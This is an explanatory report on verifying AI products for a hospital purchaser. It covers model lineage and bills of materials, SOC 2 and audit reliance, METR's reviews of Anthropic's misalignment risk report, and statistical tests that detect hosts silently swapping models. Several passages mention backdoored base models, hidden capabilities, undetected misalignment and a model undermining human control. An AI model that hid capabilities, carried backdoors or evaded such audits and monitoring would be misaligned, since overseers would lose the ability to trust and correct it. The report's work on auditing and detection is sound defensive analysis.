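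Even licence information needs checking at each step. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, audited 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects. In 35.5% of the steps from a model to an application, the application's developers had dropped restrictive clauses by relicensing on permissive terms. The hospital should therefore compare a product's licence with its parent's.

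Licence problems can also arise in ways that a parent field doesn't cover. Hong and colleagues found that the developers of OLMo 3, an open model family, avoided depending directly on Meta's Llama models because of Llama's licence. But OLMo 3's fine-tuning data included prompts from a dataset that drew on an earlier one, whose prompts Llama 3.1 had rewritten. OLMo 3 doesn't contain Llama's weights, so Llama isn't its parent in the usual sense.

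Hong and colleagues distinguish 13 ways in which one dataset or model can feed into another, including generating training data, filtering it and judging answers. They traced the ancestry of 15 model families by hand from published documents and found 2,778 dependencies, some of them nine steps back. All but one of the families had ancestors that the documents didn't name. The map for OLMo 3 has 681 models, datasets and other sources. Maps for closed models are much smaller, which Hong and colleagues attribute to how little the developers disclose.

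### A product with an undisclosed base model

A parent field is useful only if the vendor fills it in. In March 2026 Cursor, which sells an AI code editor, released the coding model Composer 2 without telling buyers that it was built on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026), the connection came out after Kimi employees examined the model. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) instead credits users who spotted references to Kimi and pressed the company. Cursor then confirmed the model's origin.

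VentureBeat reported that, according to Lee Robinson of Cursor, the Kimi model accounted for roughly 25% of the computing that went into Composer 2 and Cursor's own training for the rest. The Decoder reported that Cursor had a commercial licence through a hosting partner, and that the extra training gave Composer 2 different benchmark results from Kimi K2.5. Cursor later described its method in a paper and used it again for Composer 2.5, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

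Cursor appears to have had permission to use Kimi K2.5, and buyers couldn't have judged Composer 2's performance from Kimi's test scores. But if somebody had announced a backdoor in Kimi K2.5 that week, a company searching its products for that name would have missed Composer 2. A company with rules about which countries its technology comes from also couldn't have applied them to Composer 2.

### How complete and accurate the lists are

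Hugging Face lets publishers name a model's parent, but the field is optional and nobody verifies it. *modelDNA* (2026) cites a measurement in which more than 60% of models had no documented parent.

A model's description only sometimes reveals its base model. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) used simple software to extract model names from each description, which identified the correct base model in 54.3% of 2,055 test cases. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) instead infers a model's parent from the probabilities that models assign to certain texts. Its best setting was right 74% of the time, but it required the examples used in fine-tuning, which a buyer rarely has.

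Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used an open-source OWASP tool to generate bills of materials for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The tool scores each bill's completeness out of 100. The average score was 54.31 and the highest was 68.7.

| Field | Share of bills that had it |
|---|---|
| Name, version and identifier | 100% |
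| Licence | 73.14% |
| Datasets | 39.35% |
| Technical limitations | 16.74% |
| Safety risk assessment | 9.76% |
| Description with real content | 0.22% |
| Evaluation metrics | 0% |

Nearly every bill had a description, but only 211 of the 97,940 descriptions went beyond placeholder text, so a filled field is not necessarily useful. The zero for evaluation metrics is probably due more to the tool than to the publishers, because *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found evaluation metrics in over 90% of the 100 model cards (the descriptions publishers write for their models) it examined.

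The dataset figure may be too high for Hugging Face as a whole, because Erfan and colleagues left out rarely downloaded models. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) cites 7.1% as the share of all models there that declare their training data in the metadata.

More broadly, *ES-Trace* (2026) criticizes existing generators for mostly copying the model card, and large studies of completeness for relying on the generators' own scores. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that a third of the models on Hugging Face had no card, which leaves a generator little to copy. A high completeness score also doesn't show whether the entries are true.

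A vendor that records its training runs as they happen should be able to do better than a tool that reads public pages. *AIGen* (2026) tested a generator that collects information from the training run as well as the project's files. The generator's own developers rated 59% of 124 fields as perfect and 32% as good, and they tested only eight projects.

Tools that generate bills of materials also make mistakes on ordinary software. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) found that they were moderately accurate at detecting packages and generally poor at filling in the details. Two tools that did well at detection still agreed on only about a third of the packages in Python projects. The hospital should therefore ask how the vendor produced its bill, and check a few entries against facts it can establish itself, such as the digest of the local edition's file.

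### Elements that are hard to define

Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance* reports that Allan Friedman, who led CISA's work on bills of materials from 2021 to 2025, liked much of the G7 document but called many of its clusters "hard to measure or even hard to define" consistently across organisations. He also objected to the title, according to CyberScoop's *Major world economies spell out key elements of AI ‘ingredients list’*. The document states that its elements are not mandatory, so in his view it lists data that could be useful and sets no minimum.

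*Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026) singles out models' security controls and their input and output properties as open-ended. Two vendors could fill in "security controls" honestly, one with a sentence about encryption and the other with a link to a 40-page policy, and software could not compare the two answers.

This objection is weaker for the fields that the hospital used in its search. Friedman and Leiserson include a model's name, version, digest, licence and lineage in their own shorter list of starting elements, although they expect lineage to be hard to record after extensive retraining or merging. Disclosure is a bigger obstacle, because many of the largest commercial developers treat lineage and training data as trade secrets. Those entries will therefore often be missing for the most widely used models. Friedman and Leiserson would keep the fields anyway and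 have vendors record each gap explicitly. The hosted edition was among the seven products to ask about because of a gap recorded this way.

The G7 says that a bill of materials is not sufficient by itself, and that organisations need to connect it to vulnerability scanners and security advisories. Friedman and Leiserson write that it can show what a system is built from but can't fully capture how the system behaves at a given moment. This limitation is modest for the local edition, because the hospital controls when the file changes. It matters much more for the hosted edition, where the provider could change its filters hours after the vendor issues an accurate bill. CISA warns that issuing a new bill for every change to cloud software could overwhelm both the producer and the operator.

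### Where the law requires a list

The G7 elements and CISA's guidance create no legal duty, but the EU's Cyber Resilience Act does for products with digital elements sold in the EU. As CISA notes, the Act requires manufacturers to include a software bill of materials in their technical documentation. It came into force on 10 December 2024. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited flaws and severe incidents since 11 September 2026, and the main obligations, including the bill of materials, apply from 11 December 2027.

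Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, the bill of materials has to cover at least the product's top-level dependencies, so a vendor might list its fine-tuned model but not the parent model. Manufacturers must give the bill to the authorities on request but don't have to give it to customers. The Act excludes products that fall under the EU's medical device rules, which could include software that summarises patients' notes.

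Annex IV of the EU's AI Act requires technical documentation of a system's components, training data and testing, as Friedman and Leiserson point out, but the Act doesn't require a bill of materials. In the United States, makers of network-connected medical devices have had to include a software bill of materials in their applications to the Food and Drug Administration since 2023.

None of these laws entitles the hospital to a copy of the list, so it has to ask for one in the contract, along with notice of changes. If a vendor refuses, Friedman and Leiserson suggest a lighter requirement, under which the vendor keeps an inventory of its components and answers questions about them. The payment card industry's security standard already requires such an inventory for software. Under that arrangement, the hospital would have to ask each vendor about Larkspur 8B in September and rely on the answers,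 with no way to check whether the inventories were complete.

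## Relying on another party's assessment

The hospital also relies on other parties' statements for most of its remaining evidence, because it can't repeat an audit or a laboratory test. It has to decide how far to act on their conclusions, which they usually reached some months earlier and for many customers at once.

### A verifier's signed summary

Even the checks the hospital could do itself require staff who understand signing tools. SLSA defines a record for sharing the results of such checks, called the verification summary attestation. A verifier the buyer trusts checks a file and its attestations against a policy and signs the result. The buyer can then rely on that result without seeing the underlying attestations.

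Suppose the hospital group belongs to a purchasing consortium that checks software for its members. In May the consortium examines the local edition's file and signs the summary below. The consortium and the summary are invented.

| Field | Content | What the hospital does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier | The consortium's checking service | Confirms that it accepts this verifier, with this signing key |
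| Subject digest | SHA-256, 9f2c…41d7 | Compares it with the digest of its own copy |
| Time verified | 20 May | Decides whether that is recent enough |
| Resource | Download address of ward-summary-local-4bit | Checks that its copy came from there |
| Policy | Consortium rules for clinical models, version 4, with their digest | Reads the rules, and reads them again if the digest changes |
| Result | PASSED | Continues only if the file passed |
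| Verified level | SLSA Build Level 2 | Notes how hard the vendor's provenance is to fake |
| Dependency levels | Level 0: 5 | Notes that five inputs have no provenance |

A PASSED result means the file met this particular policy. Another verifier with laxer rules could pass a file the consortium would reject, so somebody at the hospital has to read the policy at least once. SLSA has recommended since version 1.1 that verifiers include the policy's digest, which lets a buyer notice when the rules change.

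The hospital also has to check that the key belongs to the verifier. SLSA requires buyers to accept only specific pairs of signer and verifier. For example, GitHub can sign for its own build service, GitHub Actions, but not for Google's deployment service.

The format records when the verifier did its work but does not include an expiry date. People can learn new things about a file after it has been verified, even if the file hasn't changed. When the researcher announces the backdoor in Larkspur 8B in September, the consortium's summary from May will still pass verification.

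Producers can use these summaries to keep parts of their build private, such as a supplier's name or an unannounced security fix. But a summary gives the number of dependencies at each level without naming them, so a search of the hospital's summaries for Larkspur 8B would find nothing. The verifier can list the attestations it examined but doesn't have to, so the hospital still needs the bill of materials.

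A verifier can also add its own results, provided their names don't begin with SLSA's prefix. The consortium could use one to record that a model passed a test for omitted medicines. Software would carry the label along, but a reader would need the consortium's policy to learn what the test was.

### Why a level applies to one build

The local edition has reached Level 2, although all five of its recorded inputs (the base model's four weight files and the archive of sample notes) are at Level 0. The levels in the summary are consistent because SLSA levels don't pass between a component and the product containing it, in either direction.

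SLSA rates each build separately for a practical reason. If Level 2 required every input to be at Level 2, the vendor couldn't reach it until Larkspur's developer did, and that developer would have to wait for its own suppliers. Work would have to start at the far end of the supply chain, which SLSA describes as working on the least risky component first. Separate ratings let all the parties improve at once and put the riskiest parts first. SLSA says its designers learned this from introducing other security controls at Google.

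The argument is weaker for models than for ordinary software, because the most distant input is often the base model, which is hardly low-risk. Separate ratings are still sensible, but the buyer has to check both.

To fill in the dependency field, the verifier traces the inputs, their inputs, and so on. For each one, it either checks the provenance itself or accepts an existing summary whose digest matches. It counts each dependency once, at the highest level the dependency reached.

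A buyer can set a minimum, for example that no dependency may be at Level 0, and this works better than looking at the proportion of dependencies at high levels. Suppose a product has 200 software libraries at Level 3 and a single-file base model at Level 0. Then 99.5% of its dependencies are at the top level, but the base model generates all the text the doctor reads.

An empty dependency field means the product has no dependencies. If the field is missing, the verifier is making no claim about dependencies. Software that treats the two cases alike could approve a product whose inputs nobody has examined.

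### Reading a SOC 2 report

The auditor's report in the vendor's folder is a SOC 2 report, a common format for an accounting firm's examination of a service company's controls. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants sets the criteria, which always include security. The company can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months.

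The hospital should first read the auditor's opinion, to see whether it has reservations, and then the list of tests. An auditor can give a favourable opinion overall even when some controls failed in some of the samples, and those failures appear only in the detailed results.

In the invented example, the Type 2 report covers 1 February of one year to 31 January of the next. The vendor built the local edition's file on 11 February, eleven days after that period ended, so the auditor tested how the vendor controlled its earlier builds but not this one. The vendor probably kept its controls in place in early February, but that is the hospital's inference and not part of the auditor's opinion.

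The report may also leave out subcontractors' controls. Under the carve-out method, the report describes a subcontractor's work, but the auditor doesn't test the subcontractor's controls, as they would under the inclusive method. The vendor's report carves out the provider of the hosted model, a company that receives every patient's notes in the hosted edition. The hospital therefore needs the provider's own report, which may in turn carve out the company that runs the provider's data centres.

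Most SOC 2 reports also list controls that the customer has to run. The vendor's list includes closing the accounts of hospital staff who leave and restricting who can export summaries. If a hospital files the report without reading the list, nobody may be doing these things. The list matters even more for the local edition, because the hospital runs the server. The vendor's controls over its own machines don't protect a computer in the psychiatric unit, so the hospital can mostly use only the part of the report on how the vendor builds and releases software.

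Finally, the report doesn't cover the time between the end of its period and the day the hospital relies on it. Vendors commonly cover this gap with a bridge letter, which states that their controls haven't changed materially since the period ended. The vendor's management signs the letter, and the auditor normally has no part in it. In the example, the letter covers February to April and the hospital goes live on 1 June. The hospital therefore has only the vendor's word for the build on 11 February and nothing that covers May, so it should ask for a newer letter and the date of the next report.

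Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, a legal commentary on a case of allegedly fabricated reports, also advises buyers to ask who performed the audit, whether that firm had a conflict of interest, and what has changed since the report was issued, such as new infrastructure, a new security team or new suppliers. A claim of zero incidents across dozens or hundreds of organisations should make a buyer curious.

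All this concerns the vendor's security and has no bearing on the 3 summaries in 500 that left out an allergy or a current medicine. An auditor could find every control working properly at a company whose model made ten times as many of these omissions.

### A certificate for a management system

Suppose the vendor also sends the hospital a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI. The standard sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews through which it governs its AI work. An outside certification body audits the organisation against those requirements, so the certificate does not supply the missing evidence about the model. It normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year.

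The certificate gives the organisation's name and a scope, but no model version or digest. In Ristea and Mavroudis's terms, it can't bind a claim about a model, because it contains no such claim. The vendor could replace the hosted model tomorrow and keep its certificate, provided it followed its own change procedure.

This is also why the certificate is useful. A test result describes the model as it was in March, while a working management system gives the hospital some reason to expect that the vendor will assess the next version before releasing it. The hospital should request the risk assessment that the vendor produced under that system for the June version of the assistant, because that assessment is evidence about the product itself.

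Before that, the hospital should read the certificate's scope, because a certificate for the vendor's billing software doesn't cover its clinical products. It should also ask for the statement of applicability, in which the vendor lists the standard's controls that it applies and justifies leaving out the others.

### AI Assurance Levels

The hosted edition depends on a large model from a company that the vendor's auditors never visited. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes independent audits for developers of large models that are no more than a year behind the state of the art. Auditors would get secure access to confidential information, check the company's safety and security claims, and publish conclusions that outsiders could use. Four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) would show how much confidence an audit deserves.

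| Level | How the auditor works | What an outsider can conclude | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Audits for a limited time and relies heavily on information from the company | A particular system has the stated properties, if the company's information was right | Yes. This is the peak of current practice and the recommended baseline |
| AAL-2 | Sees more confidential material, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company | The company as a whole manages its risks as stated, with less resting on its word | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
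| AAL-3 | Takes still fewer assumptions for granted and examines the full range of systems, processes and risks | Much the same, with more confidence, though serious deception remains possible | Not yet |
| AAL-4 | Verifies continuously, with methods meant to withstand deception | The company did not deceive the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet |

The levels grade the audit, not the company. Auditors could find at AAL-2 that a developer's safeguards are poor, and a buyer should trust that finding more than a favourable one at AAL-1. Even at AAL-2, the highest level anyone expects soon, the buyer has to assume that the developer didn't deliberately mislead the auditor.

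The provider's published safety evaluation in the hospital's folder doesn't reach AAL-1, because the provider assessed itself. The testing laboratory is independent, but it tested the finished assistant only for omitted medicines. The hospital can rely on the laboratory's findings about that error, but it has no independent assessment of how the provider protects the notes or decides that a model is ready for release.

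Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to follow a standard structure that covers scope, assurance level, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. Outsiders might see only a summary or a redacted version, while directors and some regulators would get the full text. So a hospital relying on such an audit would often see the conclusions but not all the reasoning behind them.

Several of the people behind the proposal work for organisations that test AI systems and would get more work from an audit requirement. Ajeya Cotra, a writer on AI risk, raises a different objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), worrying that talk of auditing is getting ahead of the science. Developers don't make structured, standardised claims that an auditor could cleanly confirm or refute. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine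 human control, and it's hard to tell whether a good score on an alignment test shows more than that training taught the model to do well on such tests.

This objection is strongest for claims about catastrophic risk. An auditor can already check whether a company encrypts patients' notes or whether it ran the tests it reported. But an audit of how dangerous a model is may add little more than a second opinion.

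### METR's review of a risk claim

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a risk report in August 2026 and obtained such a second opinion on it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of aims that its developer didn't intend, was unlikely. The argument consists of eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that undetected severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. Anthropic also claims that its safeguards would probably prevent catastrophe from the misalignment it knows about, but is less sure that they would work against pervasive misalignment it has missed.

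METR, a nonprofit that tests the capabilities and risks of AI models, gave its judgement on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk as of July 2026, but they agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because they had confidence in the safeguards or the alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

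The grounds for this conclusion matter to anyone who wants to inherit it. A sales brochure could truthfully say "METR agrees that the risk was low", but readers would probably take that as praise for Anthropic's safeguards. If the risk was low because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the conclusion gives little reassurance about a more capable successor.

The date is equally important. Anthropic's report covers its models as of 15 July, 97 days before the review came out, including an internal model slightly more capable overall than the best one it had released. Anthropic had not yet released Claude Opus 5 on 15 July, so a buyer of Opus 5 can't assume that either document is about the model it bought.

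Jurkovic and colleagues begin METR's review by stating that they relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and that their review was relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it made no redactions. The reviewers changed some wording after Anthropic's comments but none of their conclusions. Examples missing from the public version of Anthropic's report led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

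METR's next assessment, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, deals with the danger that AI could speed up AI research itself. Anthropic gave METR much more access this time, including a private version of the report and a large amount of internal data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

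METR's greater access didn't let outsiders see more. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The table distinguishes missing information from withheld information, as CISA wants a bill of materials to do.

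METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an earlier review of Anthropic's February 2026 report, is a good example of limiting a conclusion to particular models. It applies only to Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, and explicitly excludes the newer Claude Mythos Preview. METR also wrote two versions, one about the report as it stood on 27 April and one that allowed for changes it expected Anthropic to make. Few SOC 2 reports specify so carefully which text or system their conclusion covers.

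### Annual audits and the pace of releases

In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier AI developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028. The requirement applies only to these developers, so it could cover the provider of the hospital's hosted model but not a small vendor that builds on it.

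Developers release models much more often than once a year. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026, its fourth model in seven weeks by the count of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. At that rate, Google would release about 30 models between annual audits. The autumn was probably unusually busy, but even one release every two months would mean six a year.

Audits can't speed up to match the pace of model releases. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR's high-access assessment drew on about eleven weeks of data from Anthropic, from mid-August to late October. Google's four releases took less time. Auditors would fall permanently behind if they audited every release this thoroughly.

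An annual audit can still be worthwhile if it focuses on things that change slowly, such as who can stop a release, how the company protects its model files, and whether anybody reads the monitoring alerts. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) similarly argues that, for risks from misalignment, periodically assessing a whole company is much more promising than the usual practice of assessing a single model when it goes public. A developer can also run its most capable models internally for months before release, and an assessment at release comes too late to cover that use.

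The hospital could therefore use an Illinois audit as evidence about the provider's practices, much like an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but one that covers the developer's safety work. It would need more recent evidence of how the model it uses in a given month behaves.

### Who pays the auditor

A vendor chooses and pays the firm that writes its SOC 2 report. The relying parties have no say in the choice, although the report exists for their benefit. A strict auditor may lose clients to a lenient one, and a client who expects to fail can look for an easier firm. Buyers rarely notice the difference between auditors because their reports look much the same.

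Benjamin Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009) compared websites that paid to display a privacy seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known seller of such seals, with websites that did not have one. SiteAdvisor, a service that tested websites for spam and unwanted software, rated 5.4% of the TRUSTe sites as untrustworthy, against 2.5% of other sites. A visitor who relied on the seal would have been more than twice as likely to land on an untrustworthy site.

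Edelman attributes this to adverse selection. Dubious sites have the most to gain from a seal, and TRUSTe issued its seal with little checking. The Better Business Bureau's rival seal, which was harder to get, did not have this problem in Edelman's data. Visitors were wrong to treat TRUSTe's seal as a sign of a safe site, but the certified sites didn't necessarily break TRUSTe's rules, because TRUSTe certified privacy practices and SiteAdvisor measured something else.

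Annual rechecks help only if the assessor does them. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of its promised yearly recertifications between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe settled for $200,000.

In March 2026, an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, a startup that sells software to automate compliance work, of fabricating evidence for SOC 2 reports and for certificates under ISO 27001, a security standard. According to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the whistleblower also alleged that Delve sent customers to audit firms that approved the reports without real scrutiny. Mondaq reports that the allegations involve hundreds of customers and that Delve has disputed aspects of them. Both publications warn that if the certifications are flawed, the companies that relied on them may be liable.

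A valid signature on the reports wouldn't have helped those companies. The hospital should look up the firm behind the vendor's report, confirm that it holds an accounting licence, and find out what else it has audited. It should also ask whether the vendor used a compliance platform and whether that platform chose the auditor.

The strongest evidence that payment matters comes from a two-year experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Normally each factory chose and paid its own auditor, and the auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers randomly assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had a second team repeat some of the measurements. These auditors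 were 80% less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant, and the factories went on to pollute less.

Pollution is easier to audit than AI risk because a second team can measure emissions from the same chimney. This kind of audit would suit claims based on work that somebody can repeat, such as the laboratory's 500 test summaries, but would be less useful for a judgement that catastrophic risk is low.

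Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on paying auditors in ways that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. They would also require auditors to disclose financial relationships, standardise contract terms so that companies can't shop for a favourable auditor, and impose a waiting period on people who move between developers and auditors. They want a non-profit body to oversee auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones, modelled on the US board that oversees accounting firms.

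METR avoids the direct conflict of interest because it relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, according to Scripps News, although AI companies give it access to their models and free usage. Such an evaluator still needs the company's permission, and a company that disliked a review could refuse the next one. The terms have become somewhat better for readers. Anthropic could veto publication of the October review. For the November assessments, it could redact confidential information, and METR had the right to disclose any redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted material.

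## Checking that the model in service is the one assessed

Even an independent assessor's report covers only the system the assessor examined. In the invented example, the laboratory tested the hosted edition in March, and the hospital goes live on 1 June. Comparing digests would show whether the local edition had changed, but the hospital can't do this for the hosted edition because the provider keeps the files. It needs another way to find out whether the model name refers to the same system in June as it did in March.

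### When a name keeps its meaning

Ristea and Mavroudis state this requirement precisely. Let I be the set of identifiers, such as model names, and S the set of possible served configurations. A resolution is a mapping

r: I → S ∪ {⊥}

which takes each identifier to the configuration it leads to, or to ⊥ if it leads to none. With a hosted model, the result can depend on when a request arrives, from which region and through which account, so they write r(i; c) for the configuration that identifier i reaches in circumstances c. The context C is the full range of circumstances in which people will use a claim. The identifier is stable over C, written stable(r, i, C), if r(i; c) is the same configuration for every c in C. A claim about i is bound for use in C if i is stable over C and leads to some configuration at all.

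For the hospital, i is the provider's dated model name. C must include the laboratory's requests in March and every request that the hospital's sites send from June onwards. If the provider tightened a filter in May, r(i; March) and r(i; June) differ, and the laboratory's 3 in 500 result is unbound for the hospital's purposes. It is also unbound if the provider serves the hospital's region a different version from the laboratory's, even if nothing changed over time.

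The provider's model name doesn't cover the vendor's system prompt. The vendor can sign a digest of that text, but the provider's part is harder to check.

How stable a name is depends on the context. In Git, the system most programmers use to track versions of their code, a branch name is designed to move to newer code. A tag stays in place by convention, and a commit's identifier can't move because it is a digest of the commit's contents. A pinned version of a hosted model resembles a tag, because only the provider's promise keeps it the same.

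Ristea and Mavroudis count a name as unstable when it leads to "materially different" configurations, and people can disagree about what is material. Moving the model to a newer chip, for example, changes the rounding in its arithmetic and perhaps a few words of its output. The hospital would consider that material if it changed the number of missed allergies, but it would have to repeat the laboratory's test to find out.

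### A field that looked like a digest

Some providers return a label with each answer, meant to identify the system that produced it. The most detailed is OpenAI's system_fingerprint field. *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of OpenAI's interfaces, describes the field as representing the backend configuration the model runs with. If the label stayed the same as long as the configuration did, a buyer could use it much like a digest.

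Ristea and Mavroudis tested this between 11 March and 10 May 2026. About twice a day, they sent the same prompt 100 times in a row to each of six model names, using the same settings, account and IP address. They collected 11,600 responses per name, or 69,600 in total. Four of the six names were pinned versions.

| Model name | Different fingerprints | Share of the most common one |
|---|---|---|
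| gpt-4.1 | 223 | 7.2% |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 (pinned) | 163 | 8.4% |
| gpt-4o | 137 | 10.4% |
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 (pinned) | 37 | 18.8% |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 (pinned) | 129 | 10.2% |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 (pinned) | 77 | 14.8% |

Even the most stable model name had 37 fingerprints in two months. The general name gpt-4o shared 121 fingerprints with the August 2024 version, which fits OpenAI's documentation that gpt-4o pointed to that version. The May and November 2024 versions shared none with any other name. So the fingerprint seems to depend on the model version and on something that changes much more often.

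The measurement shows that a buyer can't use this field as a digest, but not that OpenAI changed the weights of its pinned versions or that the models behaved differently. OpenAI hasn't published what goes into the value, so a new value could reflect a different group of servers or a software patch. The reference page links the field only to backend changes that might affect whether the same request gets the same answer. It also marks the field as deprecated, and OpenAI's newer interface leaves it out.

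### Testing whether two sets of answers match

A buyer can also ignore the labels and compare the answers themselves. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a standard statistical question: could two samples of text have come from the same source? A model gives varying answers to the same prompt, so one changed answer proves nothing. The test instead compares the spread of answers, in five steps:

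1. Choose a fixed set of prompts. Gao and colleagues mostly used 25, each asking the model to continue a passage from Wikipedia.
2. Collect about 10 answers per prompt from the reference system, which makes 250 in all, and cut each one off at 50 tokens (the word pieces that a model reads and writes).
3. Collect the same number from the system under test.
4. Take every pair of answers to the same prompt and count the positions where both have the same token. Average this count within the reference sample, within the test sample, and between the two.
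5. Combine the averages into a distance, D = (average within reference) + (average within test) − 2 × (average between them).

If both samples come from the same source, answers match across the samples about as often as within them, and D is close to zero. For example, if pairs of answers within each sample match at 12 positions on average and pairs across the samples match at 9, D = 12 + 12 − 18 = 6.

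To decide whether 6 is large, the tester needs to know how large D gets by chance. One way to find out is to pool all the answers, split them at random into two new groups, recompute D, and repeat this a thousand times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a D as large as the original, the tester concludes that the systems differ. Because of the 5% threshold, the test wrongly flags an unchanged system 5% of the time.

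A test can also miss a real change. With 10 answers per prompt, Gao and colleagues' test had a 77.4% chance of catching a typical model altered by compression or watermarking (a hidden statistical mark in the text). It was much less able to detect that a host stored weights in 16 bits instead of 32, a mild form of compression. It nearly always detected a completely different model, except between close relatives in the Llama family, where it succeeded about three times in four.

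A 5% false-alarm rate is acceptable for a single check, but a hospital that ran the test every day would get about 18 false alarms a year. It could lower the rate to 0.1% and get about one every three years, but it would then need more answers each day to catch the same changes.

The hospital's bigger difficulty is getting a reference sample. Anyone can generate one for an open model by running the published weights, but for the provider's closed model the only possible reference is the answers it gave in March, which the laboratory must have saved. The laboratory's 500 test summaries may not help, because if each summarises a different note, there are no repeated answers from which to measure the normal spread. A laboratory that expects buyers to rely on its report in later months should therefore store several answers to each of a few dozen fixed prompts and publish them, or at least share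 them with the buyers.

### Noise that an honest host produces

A useful test has to ignore variation that doesn't matter, some of which comes from the servers running the model. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token, and at temperature zero it should always pick the most likely one. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) cites an experiment in which a large Qwen model gave 80 different answers when asked the same thing 1,000 times at temperature zero. Servers process requests in batches whose size depends on how busy they are, and the batch size affects rounding in the model's calculations.

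Hosts also legitimately set a default temperature, discourage repetition, or add their own system prompt, often without documenting it. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, warn that added prompts can change a model's text enough for a test to wrongly flag an honest host for swapping models. By Parikh's account of their results, model equality testing did so 67% of the time and a second test 53% of the time. The second test, as *DiFR* (2025) describes it, ranks each answer from the host against typically 100 answers from a local copy of the model. Wang, Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at which software tools a model calls, because they find that added prompts affect this much less.

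Gao and colleagues allowed for an honest choice of precision by comparing each host with two references, the full-precision weights and the 16-bit ones, and flagging it only if it differed from both. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, extends this to between 16 and 19 honest configurations per setting. The test looks for a host that answers most requests with the advertised model and sends the rest to a cheaper one. It scores how surprising each answer would be if it came from the advertised model, and adjusts for any shift that affects all the answers alike, such as a different temperature. It then counts the answers that are still very surprising. The limit on that count is high enough that each honest configuration would stay below it about 95% of the time.

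The test's false-alarm rate was never above 6.9% on 26 endpoints that appeared to be honest (an endpoint is one host's service for one model). When a cheaper model answered a tenth of 200 requests, the test caught the swap at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In one of the other three, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model on the developer's own platform, it never caught the swap, even with 400 requests. Loosening a test to tolerate more honest differences also makes it miss more dishonest ones, unless it can tell the two apart. Once the researchers had loosened the two older tests to tolerate the same honest variety, those tests caught nothing when a tenth of requests were swapped.

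This test costs less than $0.16 per audit, but the tester needs the advertised model's weights to score the answers, so the hospital could use it on a hosted open model but not on the provider's closed one.

### The same open model at different hosts

Hosts of open models all start from the same published files, so they are a good test of how much a model's name guarantees. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues found that 11 of 31 endpoints for Llama models gave answers detectably different from those produced by the weights Meta had released. Some endpoints differed more from Meta's weights than a different company's model would have. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

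The newer evidence is more mixed. *Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 endpoints that serve OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B. Their scores differed by up to 4.8 points on a combined quality measure and by 9.5 points on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition. A buyer who chose an endpoint by model name alone could easily get one that scores several points below the best.

Parikh's October 2026 study used a much simpler method. He asked 94 models 96 questions that call for a single word, such as "Name a smell", and recorded how often each model gave each answer. To identify an unknown endpoint, he found the model whose answer frequencies made the endpoint's answers most likely. With 40 answers, this method picked the right model 92.5% of the time, compared with 1.1% by guessing.

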